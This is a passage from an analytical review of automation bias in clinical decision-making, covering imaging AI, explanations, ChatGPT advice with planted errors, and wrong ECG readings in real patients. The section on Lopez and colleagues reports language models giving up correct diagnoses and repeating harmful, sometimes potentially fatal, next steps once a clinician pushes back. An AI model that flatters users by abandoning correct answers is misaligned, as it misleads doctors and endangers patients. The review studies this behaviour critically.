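| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
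| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

Rainey and colleagues' figures show a clear drop in accuracy with the heatmap only in examinations that contained an abnormality, although they write that it lowered accuracy on all occasions. The statistical test for examinations with an abnormality gave students and qualified radiographers equal weight. In that test, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% with the heatmap and then rose to 72.4%, and both changes were significant. Most of the fall came from the students, whose accuracy dropped from 63.3% to 50.7%.

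A heatmap without a diagnosis may be hard to use because it shows where the system detected something relevant but not which diagnosis it produced. A student who had correctly seen a fracture might lose confidence if the heatmap highlighted a different area. Rainey and colleagues cite another study that found heatmaps too coarse to rely on, which could also explain the confusion.

The participants judged images one at a time in the first two stages and the whole examination in the last, so either the extra images or the diagnosis and percentage could have helped accuracy recover then. If the extra images explained all of the improvement, accuracy should have risen whether the AI system was right or wrong. Compared with the heatmap stage, it rose by 13 points when the system was right and fell slightly when it was wrong, so the participants were probably following the diagnosis.

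From start to finish, wrong output lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. The students also said more often than the radiographers that the diagnosis had changed their minds (32.7% of the time, against 19.3%) or made them reconsider without changing their minds (27.0% against 12.9%). These answers suggest that the students were less sure of their first judgement, although the experiment did not measure their confidence directly.

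Nobody saw the system's diagnosis without its confidence percentage, so the experiment cannot show what effect the percentage had. In the four examples illustrated in the paper, the system's confidence was 83.6% and 97.0% when it was right, and 65.2% and 99.3% when it was wrong. A reader who relied on the percentage in these cases would have been most likely to defer to one of the wrong diagnoses. Participants' trust in AI fell during the study from about 4 to a little over 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, but a general loss of trust would not help them identify which diagnosis to reject. More than 40% of participants read the X-rays on a mobile phone, which may help explain why accuracy was low throughout.

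### Do explanations expose mistakes?

Regulatory guidance has called for AI models to include explanations, partly in the hope that users will make fewer errors when a model is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure. They used symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and others with a model's predictions, either alone or with image-based explanations.

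The clinicians were 73% accurate without AI, 75.9% accurate with a standard model and 61.7% accurate with a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. Explanations raised accuracy to 77.4% with the standard model and 63.9% with the biased one. The 2.2-point gain with the biased model was not statistically significant, and even if it was real, it recovered only about a fifth of the 11.3 points that the clinicians had lost by using that model. Two-thirds of them had not known that a model could be systematically biased according to patients' demographics, so many may not have known what to look for in an explanation.

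Explanations can fail to expose a mistake, and they can also make matters worse. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting the output of skin classifiers. Some participants saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a large language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.

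In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training sorted photographs into melanomas and ordinary moles. The classifier was right on 10 of each person's 12 photographs.

| What the public saw | Change in accuracy when the classifier was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
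| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Each kind of explanation increased both the gain from right predictions and the loss from wrong ones, as if people were simply following the classifier more. The loss was significantly larger with written explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.035). Even so, people given written explanations improved most overall, because the classifier was usually right. If these effects stayed the same, written explanations would help more than the prediction alone whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time.

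The written explanations were persuasive partly because the researchers gave a language model the classifier's prediction and had it write reasons for that prediction, even when it was wrong. When the classifier labelled an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, the explanation was based on the mole's asymmetry, a recognised sign of melanoma. Readers may also take fluent prose as a sign of competence. An explanation helps someone judge a prediction only if it looks different when the prediction is wrong, and these often did not. The public trusted them even when dermatologists had rated them as poor.

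The second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task. They viewed photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses, with auto-complete suggestions from a list of 445 skin diseases. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. The gain was largest with the prediction and confidence alone (25.8 points) and smallest with the written explanation (17.7 points), the reverse of the pattern among the public. But the difference between these two gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268), so the experiment does not establish that doctors do better without explanations.

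Wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy. According to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, the clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance". This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each doctor saw only two or three wrong predictions. If the doctors' first diagnoses were right as often on those photographs as on the rest, wrong advice could have displaced only about 40 correct diagnoses in the whole experiment. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the algorithm's different wrong one would also have counted as unaffected.

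The same problem affects the comparison between people who deferred to the classifier and people who did not. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the classifier was right. Deferential doctors had been less accurate at the start, and the researchers conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but a weak diagnostician would often meet the definition without deferring, because she would get the hard photographs wrong anyway. Medical students met the definition more often than doctors did on the same task, which is consistent with both explanations.

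When the classifier was right, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere among the doctors' three answers rose by 43.5 points, about twice the rise for their first answer. Many doctors apparently added the classifier's diagnosis to their list without putting it first. Doctors in a clinic can do the same by keeping their own leading diagnosis and ordering a test for the one the software suggests. In an experiment that allows only one answer, they have to either switch to the software's diagnosis or reject it.

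Written explanations may have helped doctors judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.494 with written explanations and 0.084 without AI, a significant difference, and the advantage persisted when the prediction was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that doctors were wary of the language model and so thought harder, but they did not test this. The benefit may depend on the doctor answering first. The share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher when the explanation came before the doctor's own diagnosis, though with roughly 19 doctors in each of the study's eight groups, that is a difference of about four people.

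An explanation should be more useful when it describes how the system reached its answer. The system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) searched for the visual signs that dermatologists use and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. It then listed the signs it had found and outlined them on the image. A dermatologist who cannot see a sign inside its outline has a specific reason to reject the diagnosis. Greater trust and confidence, the benefits named in the title, would not show that dermatologists used the outlines to check the diagnosis, because people can also become more confident in a wrong answer.

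A later study of explanations of this kind, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, did find that they raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on benign lesions) by 2.8 percentage points compared with an AI system that gave none. This gain could have come from accepting more right advice, rejecting more wrong advice, or both. Eye tracking also showed that the dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the system, a sign of greater mental effort.

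Other specialists gained almost nothing from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when the system also highlighted the areas its prediction was based on. Adding the highlighting did not improve accuracy significantly. The experiment was one of only eight studies in the review (15.7%) rated as having a low risk of bias.

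### When a model contradicts a clinical trial

In the experiments so far, doctors weighed the software against their own reading of an image or a patient's record. Doctors choosing a treatment also have published evidence, which the software may contradict. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments, labelled only "red" and "blue", for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Half of the physicians were trainees in internal medicine, and the rest were blood and cancer specialists, most of them still in training.

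The physicians received the information in stages, and at each stage they chose a treatment and rated their confidence. They first saw the results of a simulated randomised trial, in which patients on red lived longer without their disease worsening and side effects were similar on both treatments. They also learned whether their own patient would have qualified for the trial. They then saw a model's predictions for that patient. Finally, they learned how well the model had performed and whether its training data had included similar patients.

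The model predicted outcomes but did not recommend a treatment. Hussain and colleagues chose this format because Adam and colleagues had found, in an earlier experiment, that recommendations bias decisions more than descriptions do. Most physicians still followed the model when it predicted no survival benefit from red, even though they did not yet know how good the model was.

| Would the patient have qualified for the trial? | Had the model learned from similar patients? (not yet disclosed) | Side effects predicted by the model | Physicians who switched to blue |
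|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | As in the trial | 66% |
| Yes | Yes | Worse with red | 88% |
| No | Yes | As in the trial | 56% |
| No | Yes | Worse with red | 72% |
| No | No | As in the trial | 72% |

Hussain and colleagues interpret this as a tendency towards automation bias. However, the study did not define a correct treatment, so nobody can say whether the switches were helpful or harmful. A good prediction for one patient can be a better guide than the average result of a trial, especially when the patient would not have qualified for the trial. If the physicians made a mistake, it was to assume that the prediction was good.

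The first row gives the strongest reason to suspect over-reliance. The patient fitted the trial, which favoured red, and the model predicted no survival benefit from red and no unusual side effects. If the model's predictions meant the treatments were equally good for this patient, a physician who gave some weight to both the trial and the model should still have preferred red, yet two-thirds switched to blue. The labels may have contributed. The screen labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the model's predictions "Patient Level", which Hussain and colleagues acknowledge could have made the predictions seem more relevant.

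The physicians' confidence generally rose when they then learned that the model had been trained on similar patients, and fell when they learned that it had not. Their choices changed less consistently. For the patient in the last row, 23 of the 32 had switched to blue, but only three changed their choice again on learning that the model had not been trained on such patients. The others may have had no better source to rely on, because this patient would not have qualified for the trial either. Nine physicians changed their choice for another patient whom neither the trial nor the model's training data represented well. For that patient, the model had predicted more side effects with blue but no survival benefit from red, so the decision was probably closer.

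For three patients, the physicians also read whether the model had reproduced the trial's result in a separate group of patients. Their confidence rose when it had and fell when it had not, although the changes were significant for only one of the three patients. Afterwards, 20 of the 32 physicians could not correctly describe this check.

Six physicians discussed the patient in the last row when interviewed. One considered the warning about the training data a disclaimer and "not a big deal", because the model had performed well. The same physician said the warning increased their confidence in the model, because "it's being honest about it".

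## Disagreement with chatbots based on large language models

A doctor who uses a chatbot can question its answer, whereas the physicians in Hussain's experiment could read the model's predictions but not ask the model about them. She types in a patient's history and receives a few paragraphs that list possible diagnoses, with reasons and suggested tests. If the answer differs from her own, she can ask how it accounts for a symptom such as fever, or explain why she thinks it is wrong.

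*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes medical explanations as a key strength of language models, because they can help physicians understand and verify the reasons for a diagnosis. But a chatbot is less independent of the doctor than a classifier, which gives a mole the same label whatever she thinks of it. The chatbot's answer depends on everything she has typed, which may include her own diagnosis. It can also change when she objects, so a disagreement can end with either the doctor or the chatbot switching.

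### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

A trial in Pakistan, later published in *NEJM AI*, tested whether a chatbot's mistakes mislead doctors trained to use one. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 physicians into two groups of 22 between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference sources.

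One group's recommendations contained no errors. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, they intended these to be subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
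|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The simple differences are 11.6 and 14.4 points, somewhat smaller than the adjusted ones. The two rows also overlap considerably. Doctors earned reasoning points for supporting evidence, opposing evidence and next steps, but the top diagnosis alone earned up to 18 points, while each plausible diagnosis or correct finding earned one. The researchers first planned to give the top diagnosis only two points, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025). The lower reasoning score therefore mostly reflects the wrong final diagnoses and is weak evidence that the doctors reasoned worse in other ways.

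If these averages cover all six cases, as the design implies, they understate the effect of each planted error. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the whole gap would come from the other three, where the doctors' top diagnosis would have been right about 62% of the time instead of about 90%. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably had an even larger effect on those who read them.

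However, few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong in half of all cases. The trial measured how doctors respond to a chatbot's errors, but the total harm in practice would depend on how common those errors are. The doctors also read recommendations that the researchers had prepared, so the trial did not test what happens when a doctor questions the chatbot. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of diagnostic support from language models have also used fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations.

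### Lost help and active misleading

The comparison group received error-free advice, so the gap between the groups combines two effects. Doctors who received the planted errors did not get the help that correct advice would have given them. Some may also have given up a correct diagnosis that they would have made alone. Only the second effect makes a doctor worse off than if she had no chatbot.

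In the COPD experiment by Jussupow and colleagues, novices also diagnosed one patient without advice, so the effect of losing correct advice can be roughly separated from the effect of being misled. The novices' accuracy was 35 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice. Losing correct advice accounted for about 13 of those points, and being misled accounted for the other 22.

Qazi and colleagues had no group working without ChatGPT, so nobody can divide their gap in the same way. If the doctors alone would have been right about 62% of the time on the three altered cases, the errors did no net harm beyond depriving them of help. If they would have been right 90% of the time, the whole gap comes from the errors misleading them. Their accuracy alone would probably have been somewhere between these two figures.

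An earlier trial suggests that the lost help might have been small. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial of 50 physicians, published in 2024, in which some had a language model as well as conventional resources. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for those without the model, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had it gained very little of the help available. This looks like under-reliance, although the physicians may also have asked the model narrower questions than the researchers did when they tested it alone. Qazi's doctors may have had more help to lose because they had AI training, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more when they have had such training.

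The trial also cannot show whether doctors who were unsure were easier to mislead. Its registration specifies one assessment per case, and the outcomes don't include the doctor's diagnosis before the advice or a confidence rating. A doctor who gave the planted diagnosis may have abandoned a correct diagnosis or never reached one.

### Did experienced doctors do worse?

Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda discussed the trial in a later letter to *NEJM AI*. According to the Italian news agency LaPresse, they claim that doctors with over ten years' experience were more vulnerable to the wrong advice than their younger colleagues, and that AI training can make doctors less vigilant by giving them a sense of competence.

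LaPresse gives no figures for the more and less experienced doctors. Qazi and colleagues report no result by experience in their abstract and listed none among the outcomes in their public registrations. They planned for 25 doctors in each group, enough to detect an eight-point difference between the whole groups, but recruited 22.

A subgroup analysis of this trial could suggest that experience makes doctors more vulnerable, but establishing it would take many more doctors. The trial measured the overall effect on reasoning scores with a margin of error of about 5.7 points. If half of the doctors in each group had over ten years' experience, the margin for the difference between the two halves would be about twice that, or 11 points. The experienced doctors would have had to lose at least 11 points more than the others for the difference to be statistically significant, when the average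 loss was only 14. If fewer than half were that experienced, the margin would be wider.

The claim about training has even less support. The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled, but every doctor in it had taken the course, so it cannot show whether training made them more or less vulnerable.

In the studies of older systems, by contrast, experienced doctors generally switched less. In a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category, but only from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, also says that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

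These findings may not apply to chatbots. A radiologist with 20 years' experience has seen thousands of mammograms, but an equally experienced physician may not have thought about some of the diseases in a set of written cases since medical school. She might depend on a chatbot more than a recent graduate would. Testing this possibility would require a trial with enough doctors at each level of experience.

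### Fluency as a cue

Branda attributes the doctors' errors to the chatbot's articulate, unhesitating answers, because people take fluency for competence. NEJM Clinician calls the danger a "fluency trap". The idea is plausible because a person's hesitation is often informative. A colleague who pauses, or says she has seen only one such case, gives the listener a reason to check. A chatbot can write just as smoothly when its diagnosis is wrong as when it is right, so a doctor who judges by the prose loses that warning.

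Qazi's trial does not test this explanation, because both groups received advice from the same chatbot and the only difference was whether the advice contained errors. Much of the concern about fluency in medical training comes from opinion pieces and surveys, according to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*. The experiment by Xu and colleagues came closer to a test by comparing predictions that had written explanations with predictions alone. When the prediction was wrong, only the public clearly did worse with the written explanations.

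Even that comparison changed two things, because an explanation adds reasons as well as fluent prose. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong diagnosis with the same reasons, in smooth prose for some and awkward prose for others. If doctors followed the smooth version more often, the difference would be due to the prose.

### Students before and after a chat

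In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied 185 second-year medical students who had not yet started hospital placements. The students were given a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then worked through a case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

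The rankings became more accurate for 65 students, became less accurate for 26, and did not change in accuracy for 94. The chatbot therefore seems to have helped 2.5 times as many students as it harmed. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, which is consistent with automation bias.

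The ratings are weak evidence for that conclusion. A student who has rearranged her list after using a chatbot will naturally report that it influenced her, whether the changes made the list better or worse. To find out whether she could tell good influence from bad, the researchers would have had to ask her how likely each change was to be an improvement.

The students who had done worst at first gained the most. They had the most room to improve, but some had probably also been unlucky or careless the first time and would have done better on any second attempt. The study had no group that ranked the diagnoses twice without the chatbot, so some of the 65 improvements and 26 losses may have come from students reconsidering on their own.

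### When the doctor influences the chatbot

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a clinician's opinion influences a language model's advice, the reverse of the effect in the studies above. They tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some versions differed only in how much computation the model spent on reasoning before it answered. No doctors took part in the conversations, and the researchers supplied written opinions of the kind a clinician might type. They ran each case 20 times in each version.

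Each model first received the case alone and listed possible diagnoses and next steps. It then received the same case with an expert's lists and an instruction to do its own analysis. Despite that instruction, the model's answers moved towards the expert's. The share of runs in which the model and the expert had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three next steps in common rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

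The expert's list always included the correct diagnosis, and when given the list, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Lopez and colleagues could not tell how much of this increase came from better reasoning and how much from copying, so a doctor who types in the right diagnosis and finds it in the reply may have learned nothing new.

In another set of runs, the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis. The models then included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they had seen only the case. GPT-4o, which generated the advice in Qazi's trial, dropped 29.8 points, while two versions of Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-5 without extended reasoning dropped from 75.5% to 65.1%, so a doctor who had missed the correct diagnosis would still often have seen it in the model's list.

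The misleading opinions also included harmful next steps of the kind an inexperienced clinician might suggest. Clinicians graded how badly each step could hurt a patient. The table shows how many of these steps the models repeated, averaged across the 21 versions.

| Worst likely harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
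| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

A doctor usually asks a question once, so the middle column overstates her risk of getting a particular harmful suggestion. The last column shows which suggestions she would probably see again. Because the columns differ, she could reduce the risk by asking the question several times and keeping only the steps that appear in most of the answers. Lopez and colleagues found that this kept about 73% of an expert's helpful suggestions and removed most of the harmful ones.

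Some models would have recommended a few of these harmful steps even without seeing the clinician's opinion. The version of Gemini 3 Pro with the most reasoning repeated 39.0% of the mildly harmful suggestions at least once, but seeing the opinion barely increased its overlap with the harmful plan. GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34.2 points, and it repeated 77.8% of the suggestions that could have led to death. Judging by the percentages, there were only 27 suggestions in that category, so small differences between models on those suggestions mean little.

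### What a chatbot's agreement is worth

A doctor can also influence a chatbot after it has given its own answer. Lopez and colleagues had each model choose a diagnosis and then presented an argument against it. They argued for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when it was right. They used only runs in which the correct diagnosis was already on the model's list.

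| Model | Changed to the correct diagnosis when the clinician was right | Gave up the correct diagnosis when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o accepted nearly every correction and nearly every mistake. Extra reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also harder to correct, so it kept most of its correct answers and most of its wrong ones.

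When a chatbot switches to a doctor's answer, how strongly this suggests she is right depends, by Bayes' rule, on how much more often it switches when she is right than when she is wrong. In these figures, the ratio for GPT-4o is 100 to 97, so its agreement is almost no evidence. For GPT-5 with reasoning, the ratio is about 4 to 1, so its agreement is informative, though rare.

The GP who assessed the mole was 55% sure that it was benign, and she should have lowered this to 23% after software with 80% accuracy labelled it "malignant". Suppose the software is a chatbot that responds to objections as GPT-4o did in these cases, and it changes its answer to "benign" when she objects. The chance that the mole is benign is now about 24%. But if she forgets that she caused the change and treats the new answer as an independent opinion from an 80% accurate system, she will think the chance is 83%.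 If the chatbot responded as GPT-5 with reasoning did, the same change of answer would justify raising the chance to about 55%, her original estimate.

This is why a chatbot that changes its answer too easily can be dangerous even when its first answer was right. The disagreement gave the doctor a reason to look again, and her objection removed that reason without adding any evidence about the patient. The result resembles the false confirmation in the COPD experiment, where the doctor and the system happened to agree on a mistake, except that here the doctor caused the agreement. If she includes her diagnosis in her first message, she may never learn that the chatbot would have disagreed.

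A chatbot should still change its answer for good reasons. The doctor may have examined the patient and noticed something that she left out of her message. In 20 of the 21 versions, plausible wrong diagnoses were more persuasive than weak ones, so most models responded somewhat to the quality of an argument. However, GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 78.5% of the time even when the suggested diagnosis was one that no expert would have considered.

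The effect of giving reasons for an objection varied between models. GPT-5 without extended reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when they did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often with reasons (42.9%) than without (73.9%). A doctor who learned to test one chatbot's answers by arguing with it could therefore be misled by another. All the models tested have successors, which may behave differently.

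When Lopez and colleagues began a clinician's misleading opinion with a statement that the clinician was not confident in it, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered most of it. The models still benefited from expert opinions, but the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. A doctor who admits doubt may therefore get a more independent answer than a colleague who is confidently wrong, even though the colleague needs it more.

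For models that easily change their answers to agree with the user, Lopez and colleagues advise doctors to get the chatbot's answer before entering their own reasoning. This keeps the doctor's reasoning from influencing the answer, but seeing the answer first may sway the doctor. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. A doctor can avoid both problems by writing down her diagnosis first and leaving it out of the chat.

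## From a wrong suggestion to wrong care

A doctor who accepts an algorithm's wrong suggestion has made a wrong diagnosis, but the patient may not be harmed. A later test may reveal the mistake, or the right and wrong diagnoses may call for the same treatment. Harm follows only if the wrong diagnosis changes what somebody does and nobody notices the mistake in time. Researchers have measured some of these steps much better than others.

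| Step | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| The system gives wrong advice | Error rates in laboratories and in some hospitals and clinics |
| The doctor accepts it | Acceptance in many experiments and a few studies of patients' records |
| The patient gets the wrong tests or treatment | Plans for invented patients, and the care of real patients after wrong electrocardiogram readings |
| The wrong diagnosis stays in the record | The number of patients left with one in an electrocardiogram study, but not its effect on their later care |
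| The patient comes to harm | Individual cases, and studies with too few patients to estimate a rate |

### Wrong suggestions in a mammogram experiment

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported some of the largest effects of wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

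| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are larger than the harm the wrong suggestions did. The radiologists saw the suggestions from the start, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists working without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. As in Qazi's trial of ChatGPT, the falls therefore include both the loss of correct advice and the effect of being misled.

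The AI system was also imaginary. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the readings had no consequences for patients and that 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. The most experienced radiologists were about 37 percentage points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. At 12 wrong suggestions in 40, this lowers their average accuracy by 11 points, but at one in 40 it would lower it by less than one point.

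It is harder to predict how readily radiologists would accept each wrong suggestion in practice. Radiologists who catch several mistakes in one session have more reason to be wary than those who have used a reliable system for months. The experiment exaggerates how often radiologists receive wrong advice, but it could either exaggerate or understate how often they follow it.

Two smaller studies did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. On scans where the AI system marked an aneurysm that was not there, the inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but in only 7 of 30 with them. The very experienced readers called it normal in 19 of 30 either way. Experience seems to have protected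 these readers completely, which it did not do for Dratsch's radiologists, but the groups were very small.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the other study, which concerned cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. Ten British breast-screening readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors among the 60 examinations, so this result is also weak evidence of how often AI makes readers miss a cancer in practice.

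### From the diagnosis to the plan

A wrong BI-RADS category does not always change a woman's care. If a radiologist puts a normal mammogram in the category for harmless findings, the woman still returns to routine screening, but if it goes in the category for suspicious findings, she will probably have a biopsy.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with radiology residents. Even with correct AI output, residents early in their training chose the right category for only 44.0% of malignant cases, but the right management for 92.0%. An experiment that scores only the category can therefore make the effect on patients look worse than it would be.

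In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) asked fifty British GPs for both a diagnosis and a plan for each of ten skin lesions. Three-quarters of the GPs had less than five years' experience. The GPs looked at a photograph of each lesion, read about the patient and answered, then saw the output of a fictitious AI system and answered again. The output was wrong for two lesions, calling a benign one malignant and a malignant one benign.

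| Lesions | Correct diagnoses before and after the output | Correct plans before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Five everyday lesions, output right | 73.6% → 86.8% | 82.4% → 90.0% |
| Three uncertain lesions, output right | 37.5% → 54.0% | 44.0% → 62.5% |
| Two lesions, output wrong | 46% → 22% | 54% → 25% |

When the output was wrong, the numbers of correct diagnoses and correct plans both fell by more than half. By the earlier estimate, Goddard's GPs gave up only about a third of their correct prescriptions when the advice was wrong.

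Micocci and colleagues report that only 10% of the GPs disagreed with the wrong output. They calculated this from an index that combines each GP's answers on the two lesions. Because one lesion was malignant and the other benign, a GP could apparently score above zero only by getting both right. The 10% would then leave out any GP who rejected one wrong diagnosis and accepted the other, which would explain why as many as 22% of the final diagnoses were correct.

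The drop in correct plans is most worrying for the malignant lesion, because British GPs should refer a patient urgently if the chance of cancer is 3% or more. The GP who is 55% sure that a mole is benign puts the chance of cancer at 45%. If software with 80% accuracy labels the mole "benign", Bayes' rule lowers that chance to 17%, which is still far above 3%, so she should refer the patient whichever label she sees. The referral rule ought to protect patients from a false "benign", but the GPs in the experiment chose significantly fewer correct plans for both the malignant and the benign lesion.

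Two lesions are too few to show how GPs respond to wrong advice in general. The GPs also knew they were in a simulation with no real AI system, and none of them answered twice without AI output. Those who regularly used a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin, were better at rejecting the wrong output, but only about five GPs counted as rejecting it.

### Wrong electrocardiogram readings in real patients

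The best evidence on what happens to actual patients comes from older software that reads electrocardiograms. This software sometimes reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, in people who do not have it. Doctors often treat the condition with anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding.

In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) re-read 2,298 electrocardiograms that software had labelled atrial fibrillation, taken from 1,085 hospital patients. The label was wrong on 442 of them, from 382 patients. The researchers then checked those patients' records to see what their doctors had done.

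In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) did the same for 988 patients at 31 Swedish primary care centres. They included atrial flutter, a related rhythm that doctors treat with the same anticoagulants.

| | Bogun and colleagues | Lindow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a wrong reading | 382 | 89 |
| Doctor did not correct it | 92 (24%) | 36 (47% of the 77 whose doctor's own reading was on record) |
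| Patient received unneeded drugs | 39, including heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants | 12 started anticoagulants |

When a doctor let the wrong reading stand, about two in five of the hospital patients and one in three of the Swedish patients received drugs they didn't need. In the hospital study, 90 patients also had unnecessary tests. The Swedish doctors sent ten patients to an emergency department and referred one for cardioversion, a procedure to restore a normal heart rhythm.

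The Swedish doctors may have accepted more wrong readings because they were generalists. In nine cases they asked a cardiologist, who corrected the reading every time. About half of the patients were there for a routine visit, and only 3% had complained of palpitations, so for most of them the first suggestion of atrial fibrillation came from the software.

Patients' records cannot show how many of the doctors would have made the same mistake without the software. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues that gives some idea. Trainee doctors read 57% of electrocardiograms correctly without a computer reading and 48% correctly with a wrong one. The wrong readings lowered the trainees' accuracy, but they would have misread 43% of the electrocardiograms anyway.

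None of the 12 Swedish patients on unneeded anticoagulants had a recorded major bleed, but this is weak evidence that the treatment was safe. Major bleeding affects roughly 3 to 4 in every 100 people who take these drugs for a year, so we would expect only one major bleed every two or three years among 12 patients.

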